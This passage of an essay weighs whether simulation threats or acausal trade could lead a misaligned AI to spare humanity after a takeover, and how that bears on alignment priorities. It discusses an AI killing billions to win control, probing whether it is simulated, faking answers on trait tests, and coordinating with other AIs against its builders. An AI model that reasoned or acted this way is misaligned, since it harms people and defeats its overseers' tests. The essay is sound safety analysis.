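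Survivors who want to help might not do so by rewarding the AI for sparing humans. Habryka pointed out that they could recreate the Earth in their own universe, and Soares suggested that they might run rescue simulations of the dead. If they only want people like us to go on living, these options are probably easier than rewarding the AI, but they don't stop it from killing anyone on Earth. Matolcsi's plan therefore needs survivors who care whether people in other worlds physically survive, not only whether similar people are alive somewhere.

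### What if other simulators want the opposite?

Soares asks why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews in addition to paperclips. In the illustration above, suppose the AI also considers simulators who would give it one billionth for killing humans. If its credence in them exceeds about 0.9%, compared with 1% for the friendly simulators, it no longer expects to gain by sparing humans.

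Matolcsi thinks successful humans are the most obvious candidates, since they have the clearest reason to simulate Earth at this particular moment. Other AIs could run simulations that reward making paperclips, but few would have any special interest in what happens to Earth. Humans would, and some might give up a galaxy to save it. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that simulators might reward something else, such as making corkscrews, because simulators who want corkscrews could make them elsewhere.

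The AI itself is a more serious rival to human simulators. Lucius Bushnaq suggested in a reply that an AI that had taken over could simulate its younger self many times and let the copies pursue their goals freely. If humans usually lose, the AI would have far more resources for simulations than humans would, and could make its younger self nearly certain that it was in one of the AI's simulations rather than a human one. Matolcsi answered that the AI would have to match the rewards humans offer as well as the number of simulations. An AI that values planets linearly wouldn't give up many planets to keep one, while some humans would.

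Bushnaq doubted that either side's simulations would matter in the end. If humans have only a small chance of winning, he expected them to get a share of roughly that size in any bargain. He didn't know whether that share would keep them alive for an hour, a year or a billion years. Greenblatt thought one part in 100 million of the AI's expected resources should be enough to prevent it from killing humans.

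### Could the AI tell that it was real?

Soares expects an AI to know when it has reached the real world, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could build today and is the first world where the AI can find a proper explanation of how it came to exist. The AI could test this by trading on the stock market and seeing whether prices react as they would in an economy of billions of real people, or by solving a problem that takes an enormous amount of computation.

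Those tests would expose a simulation made by present-day humans, but Matolcsi's simulators control galaxies. If computers weren't good enough, they could let life evolve on a physical planet under a sky of fake stars and watch until it built an AI. He adds that they could interfere with the AI's senses or even its reasoning.

The rule against checking is harder to defend. The AI has to bind itself and all its successors for a billion years, and Matolcsi admits that this may require it to solve alignment for itself. It also has to make this commitment before it becomes much more capable or much better informed. If it needs a superintelligence's help to make the promise binding, it may find out where it is before it has finished. Greenblatt raised the related problem that an AI gives up the most by sparing humans during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting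 what distant civilizations or simulators will do.

Soares also argued that the survivors would waste resources on AIs that never existed, because they don't know which AI killed the people they want to save. He withdrew this objection while settling the terms of a bet that Matolcsi had offered him, conceding that the simulators could wait for evolved aliens in their own territory who were about to launch a misaligned AI, and test that AI. But he then asked why the simulators would hide, since they could introduce themselves to the AI and buy its makers, or copies of them, for a star. Soares therefore thinks the simulation scheme amounts to the sale of stored minds, in which the buyers might want anything. Matolcsi still favoured running some simulations, because an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach would otherwise have no reason to spare anyone.

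### Would it care about the reward?

An AI that cares only about its own universe would gain nothing from an offer of planets outside it. One that dismisses simulation arguments would also ignore the offer. Matolcsi imagines such an AI refusing to give up "a nice, tangible planet" for simulators it has never seen. He suspects that such an AI would struggle to take over the world, but notes that some shrewd politicians would reason the same way.

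He wrote his post partly to give a future AI evidence that humans intend to reward it for sparing them. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) similarly addresses an unfriendly AI directly and gives it practical reasons not to exterminate humanity. An AI can learn from such texts what some humans want, but they are weaker evidence that anyone will be able to provide the reward.

AIs that only want to survive, or to finish some limited task, might accept much less. Matolcsi suggested that simulators could guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed the world to an aligned successor, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither. But anyone else running simulations could make a similar offer, and he later agreed that this more ambitious plan probably wouldn't work.

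Other AIs might want something that no decent simulator would provide. Matolcsi proposes offering an AI that loves hunting foxes thirty planets of robot foxes that feel nothing, instead of ten planets of real ones. He accepts that there may be no acceptable deal with some AIs.

The simulations could also harm the people inside them, since a convincing AI takeover needs people to live through it. Matolcsi would rather use actors or unconscious imitations. If the AI could detect these substitutes, he would give everyone who suffered an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

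### How much of humanity would survive?

Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets only if it left people alone, and fewer for each person it killed. He would still give two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free, and up to two if it killed everyone physically but kept them running as conscious copies. He doesn't ask for a perfect society, so the AI doesn't have to understand everything humans value. Soares thinks that even if he is wrong and humans do get something, it might be only a few kilograms of computing material that could run copies of people.

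The reward also does little to restrain the AI while it is still fighting for control. In the illustration, the expected reward is 10<sup>−11</sup> of the universe, so the AI would gain on balance from killing a billion people if that raised its chance of winning by more than about one in 100 billion. Habryka noted that living humans can also threaten the AI's position, for example by building a rival. Matolcsi accepts that his argument wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons if they brought it closer to controlling the world, and he largely agrees with Christiano's estimate that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions.

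## How much should this change which AI we build?

Anyone deciding how hard to work on alignment needs to know how much a misaligned AI might be worth compared with an aligned one. A few people have estimated this or something close to it, but their estimates measure different things.

### What the guesses measure

In his 2018 essay, Christiano guessed that a misaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover 25% of the expected value we lose by building it. He thought further reflection could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. The 25% includes any good the AI does with the stars it controls, so acausal cooperation accounts for only part of it.

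If we score an empty universe as 0, an aligned AI as 1 and a misaligned AI that achieves its goals as w, alignment gains us 1 − w. If w is 25%, Christiano's figure, preventing a takeover is three quarters as valuable as it would be if the AI's future were worthless. If w is 90%, it is a tenth as valuable.

An average of 25% could mean that every misaligned AI is worth 0.25, or that one in four is worth 1 and the rest nothing. In the first case it hardly matters which misaligned AI we get, but in the second, a reliable way to recognize the good ones would raise w from 0.25 to 1 without anyone solving alignment. Christiano considered the question of which AIs are good successors so neglected and urgent that it was his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

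Finnveden thinks ECL alone is unlikely to make preventing AI takeover less than half as useful, which amounts to saying that w is probably below 50%. That weight applies only if many distant AIs that practise ECL would endorse what our AI does with its resources. He points out that AIs might not have universe-wide values by default, or any sympathy for ECL. If w were 10% for AIs with suitable values, but only one misaligned AI in five had them, the average w would be 2%.

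His estimate that ECL makes some work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable applies instead to getting misaligned AI to treat alien civilizations better. If that work was worth 1% as much as alignment before we considered ECL, it would now be worth 1.5% to 10% as much.

In an online discussion of how much value would survive a takeover, one commenter suggested that perhaps half the value of misaligned AI control comes from acausal trade and half from the AI itself. Leaving trade aside, the same person guessed that human control would achieve about two thirds of what their own ideal values could, and AI control about one ninth. If trade doubles the AI's figure to two ninths and adds nothing to the human one, the gain from alignment falls from five ninths to four ninths. But an aligned civilization could trade too, and if it gained the same extra ninth, the gain from alignment would be five ninths again.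 Acausal trade therefore weakens the case for alignment only if a misaligned AI would gain more from it, by our values, than we would.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt rate futures on a scale where 0 is the outcome under an AI that maximizes something worthless and 1 is the best achievable future. The zero point already includes part of what acausal trade would add. Greenblatt guesses that if humans stay in control and most resources belong to countries about as democratic as France, the future would score only 0.1 or 0.2. He thinks most of the remaining value would be lost because people don't reflect carefully on what to do with the universe, or still disagree after they have.

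This 10% or 20% and Christiano's 25% are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show that misaligned AI does better than humanity. Christiano's scale assigns 1 to what we would get from an aligned AI, while Greenblatt's assigns 0.1 or 0.2 to an aligned AI under ordinary human control. Greenblatt's scale also sets misaligned AI at zero by definition, however much it gains from trade.

### Takeover compared with extinction

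A higher w makes preventing takeover less important, but makes it more important that somebody from Earth survives to use the universe. Greenblatt puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 35%. At that risk, the expected value of our future is 0.65 + 0.35w if we avoid extinction from other causes.

If humans went extinct, though, aliens might settle some of the space we left unclaimed. Finnveden once estimated that they could reach about two thirds of the space that humans could reach first. The table assigns that two thirds to aliens and, for simplicity, gives their values the same weight w as a misaligned AI's, although Finnveden expects aliens' values to deserve more.

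| Weight on the others' values (w) | Gain from preventing a takeover | Gain from preventing extinction, no aliens | Gain from preventing extinction, aliens take two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

At a weight of 50%, preventing extinction is about 1.7 times as valuable as preventing takeover if there are no aliens, and about equally valuable if there are. Finnveden argues more generally that ECL lowers the value of both kinds of work, so the effects partly cancel when we choose between them. He adds that intelligence might evolve again on Earth, which would leave only about a tenth of the space unclaimed and lower the value of preventing extinction further. Neither kind of work becomes unimportant at any weight up to 50%.

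### Could the weight be negative?

Some people think a misaligned AI's future would be worse than an empty universe. An AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain turned out to be the most efficient way to control them. If that made w equal to −0.5, alignment would gain us 1.5 instead of 1.

Another reason is that if alien civilizations we would value are going to spread into our part of the universe, an AI that gets there first takes the space from them. The commenter who attributed half of misaligned AI's value to trade accepted this. They judged such an AI somewhat worse than no civilization from Earth at all, but considerably better than nobody ever using the resources.

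A critic in the same discussion worried that some AIs elsewhere might be vulnerable to acausal manipulation or threats from agents they never meet, and that a misaligned AI from Earth would compete with better civilizations to exploit them. The critic also argued that our universe is such a small part of reality that a civilization's influence elsewhere could matter more than anything it does here. If a misaligned AI's influence elsewhere were harmful, that harm could cancel the benefits of its trades for us.

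The commenter replied that distant agents will adjust their behaviour only as much as they care about what happens to our resources, so if those resources are a tiny part of what they care about, our influence on them is tiny too. The commenter doubted that extortion would claim more than 5% of usable resources and guessed that the gains from trade might be worth 10% of our universe, but was wildly uncertain about both. The reply deals well with the size of our influence, but it leaves open whether that influence would help or harm, since a civilization with little influence elsewhere can still use it badly.

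### Counting the golden rule once

Part of w may come from caring about an AI's goals for their own sake, and part from linked decisions. Dai worried that people might count the golden rule in both parts. Christiano thinks the intuition behind the rule comes before any clear separation between values and decision theory, so we can't simply assign it to one or the other.

In Finnveden's figures for aliens, which use his guess of one third for the correlation, ECL raises the weight on a random civilization's values from 18% to 45%, or 2.5 times. Suppose half of the 18% came from the golden rule, which ECL already covers. Then the starting weight should be 9% and the final weight 39%, or 4.4 times as much. Removing the double counting lowers the final weight but raises the multiplier, so a large boost from ECL can go with a smaller overall reason to help.

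We can check for double counting by asking whether any generosity we feel towards the pi-calculator would remain if no distant agent could ever respond to our choice. Another commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether something like double counting explains why we care more about friends and family. Perhaps it does, and people don't usually think they should correct for it. That may be why Christiano thought he might endorse some double counting.

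### Keeping the choice open

Christiano would still strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build a misaligned one that was probably a good successor. People with an aligned AI can think for longer before doing anything irreversible. If they conclude that the aliens in a simulation, or the pi-calculators, should have some of the universe, they can hand it over then, whereas they couldn't undo the release of a misaligned AI.

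Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned AI is worth 1 and that a certain successor is equally likely to be worth 1.2 or nothing. Releasing the successor now has an expected value of 0.6. Building an aligned AI first, studying the question, and releasing the successor only if it turns out to be good has an expected value of 1.1, the average of 1.2 and 1.

The extra 0.1 depends on people using the option. If they hand over the universe in only 20% of the cases where they should, the aligned AI is worth 1.02. Greenblatt's low score for human control suggests that such failures could be common. But even if people never used the option, releasing the successor would be the better choice only if we were more than 83% sure it was good. So most of the aligned AI's advantage in this example comes from avoiding a bad successor, and only a little from being able to choose a good one later.

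The comparison changes if we probably can't build an aligned AI. Even with a 50% chance of alignment, and extinction otherwise, the plan worth 1.1 falls to 0.55, and releasing the successor at 0.6 is slightly better. Christiano considered a good successor a plausible "Plan B" in this situation. He also feared that the idea would encourage unjustified optimism, which people couldn't correct through experience because we only get to build AI once.

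Greenblatt gives an example of how far this kind of calculation can lead. Suppose a 5% risk of takeover comes with a human future worth 10% of the maximum, and an intervention would raise that future's value to 50% but the risk to 80%. The intervention would raise the average value from 9.5% to 10%. He calls this only naively better and objects to making such a trade. It would also benefit people with his values at the expense of everyone who mainly wants to live. Still, by the same calculation, improving what humans would do with an aligned AI might be as valuable as making takeover less likely, if both are equally easy.

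Shlegeris ranked acausal trade and coordination third among the things that most affect how well the future goes, while Greenblatt placed acausal risks among several smaller ones. Both still favour putting most effort into preventing takeover, because they think people can do more about it.

### Does waiting lose anything?

Some deals are available only to people who don't yet know how things will turn out. Alice and Bob each have an independent 50% chance of losing all their savings. If they agree in advance to share whatever is left, each person's chance of ending up with nothing falls from 50% to 25%. If Alice first finds out whether she will lose her savings, she will want the deal only if she will, so Bob will refuse if he knows that she found out.

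In ordinary life, Alice might look without Bob finding out. That is probably much harder in acausal cooperation, because Bob's decision to take part already depends on his model of how Alice behaves. A civilization that learns all it can about the universe to keep its options open may therefore lose the chance to pool risks with others. Forethought warns that rapid AI progress could make our knowledge of distant civilizations grow very quickly, and suggests working out beforehand which information would be good to have and which calls for precautions.

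When a commenter pressed Christiano on trades that have to be made from behind such a veil of ignorance, he agreed that postponing them would lose some value, but tended to think it wasn't much. One possible remedy is to promise now that once you understand which commitments would have been reasonable, you'll act as though you had made them. The commenter who suggested this thought it would probably work well enough in practice. The promise might not satisfy partners who can foresee that you'll decide what was reasonable only after learning whether you won.

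Committing early is also dangerous. In a commitment race, each side rushes to commit to a demand before the other does, and both lose if the demands are incompatible. Finnveden thinks ECL might discourage this, since a premature commitment risks leaving everyone worse off, which makes it uncooperative.

None of this gives humans much reason to release a misaligned AI sooner. That AI would learn about the universe just as quickly as an aligned one, and humans would have no say over what it committed to beforehand. If early commitments matter, humans can make them while trying to build an aligned AI, which could then carry them out.

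### Cooperation among the powerful

An AI could be an excellent partner in acausal cooperation and still leave humans with nothing. One commenter raised this possibility in response to a proposal for AIs that combine humanlike reasoning with humanlike social instincts. After long reflection, such AIs might conclude that they should value only their own interests and cooperate only because decision theory recommends it. They would then cooperate with agents strong enough to offer something in return, here or in other universes, but not with humans who had already handed over power.

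The proposer agreed that agents can cooperate without friendship or compassion, but thought a future without those feelings would be bad and doubted that any amount of reflection would change that view. A humanlike AI might want these feelings for their own sake, as most people do, and keep wanting them however long it reflected. But an AI could direct all its compassion at other AIs, so it would still matter whom it felt these things for. The proposer agreed that this needs careful design.

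This objection is serious for people on Earth, but less so for human values elsewhere. If a distant civilization aligned its AI with values like ours, that civilization is one of the powerful agents, and a selfish AI here has a reason to do its part in a bargain with it. People on Earth would still benefit only if some powerful agent wanted them in particular to survive. Forethought thinks trade with distant civilizations is reasonably likely to lead an AI to leave humans a small utopia, but also suggests giving the AI some concern for what humans want, in case the trade doesn't happen.

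### Making misaligned AI less bad

Most people who take these arguments seriously would still try to align AI rather than misalign it on purpose. In case alignment fails, they would also give the AI traits that would make it a better neighbour. Forethought's list includes following evidential rather than causal decision theory, having no spiteful wish to frustrate others' preferences, and valuing each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such traits may be easier to produce than obedience, and researchers can study how training affects them in existing language models.

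Researchers could train some models only on zero-sum games, train others on cooperative games as well, and compare how spiteful they become. They could also check whether a model that recommends cooperation cooperates when it has to act. If developers ended up with several models that they couldn't fully align, they might deploy the one that did best on these tests. Forethought calls this a desperate measure with a large chance of failure, since a model might recognize the test and fake its answers. Researchers also can't easily recreate a situation in which humans have lost control, so good behaviour in training might not carry over to it.

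It is often unclear whether a trait would help. An AI that cares only about its immediate surroundings is unlikely to mind what other civilizations do, which makes conflict less likely. But distant agents can't offer it anything, so it has no reason to trade with them or to spare humans on their behalf. An AI that cares about the whole universe has more reason to trade, but is also more likely to come into conflict with other civilizations. Similarly, EDT might lead an AI to help distant civilizations, but it might also help the AI coordinate with other misaligned AIs against the people who built it. These tradeoffs add to the difficulty, described earlier, of guessing which goals distant AIs would like ours to have.

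Preventing suffering may be a safer aim, because it probably has more supporters. Finnveden suggests that many aliens could share our concern about suffering even if few share our complicated ideas of a good future. If ten times as many agents shared our concern about suffering as shared those ideas, but their choices were only half as correlated with ours, ECL would multiply the value of preventing suffering by five, relative to pursuing our own idea of a good future. Making AIs less spiteful is one way to prevent suffering, and it would be worth doing even for someone who gives no weight to acausal cooperation.

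Trying to reduce spite by teaching an AI human morality could backfire. Many people's idea of justice includes punishment for its own sake, and an AI that learned it imperfectly might come to value suffering it considered deserved. An AI that learned human values almost correctly, but with one crucial error, could also do more harm than one that only maximizes paperclips.

Forethought considers all these measures significantly worse than successfully aligning AI. It estimates that being able to influence several such traits makes research on AI personalities perhaps three times as exciting, not a hundred times.
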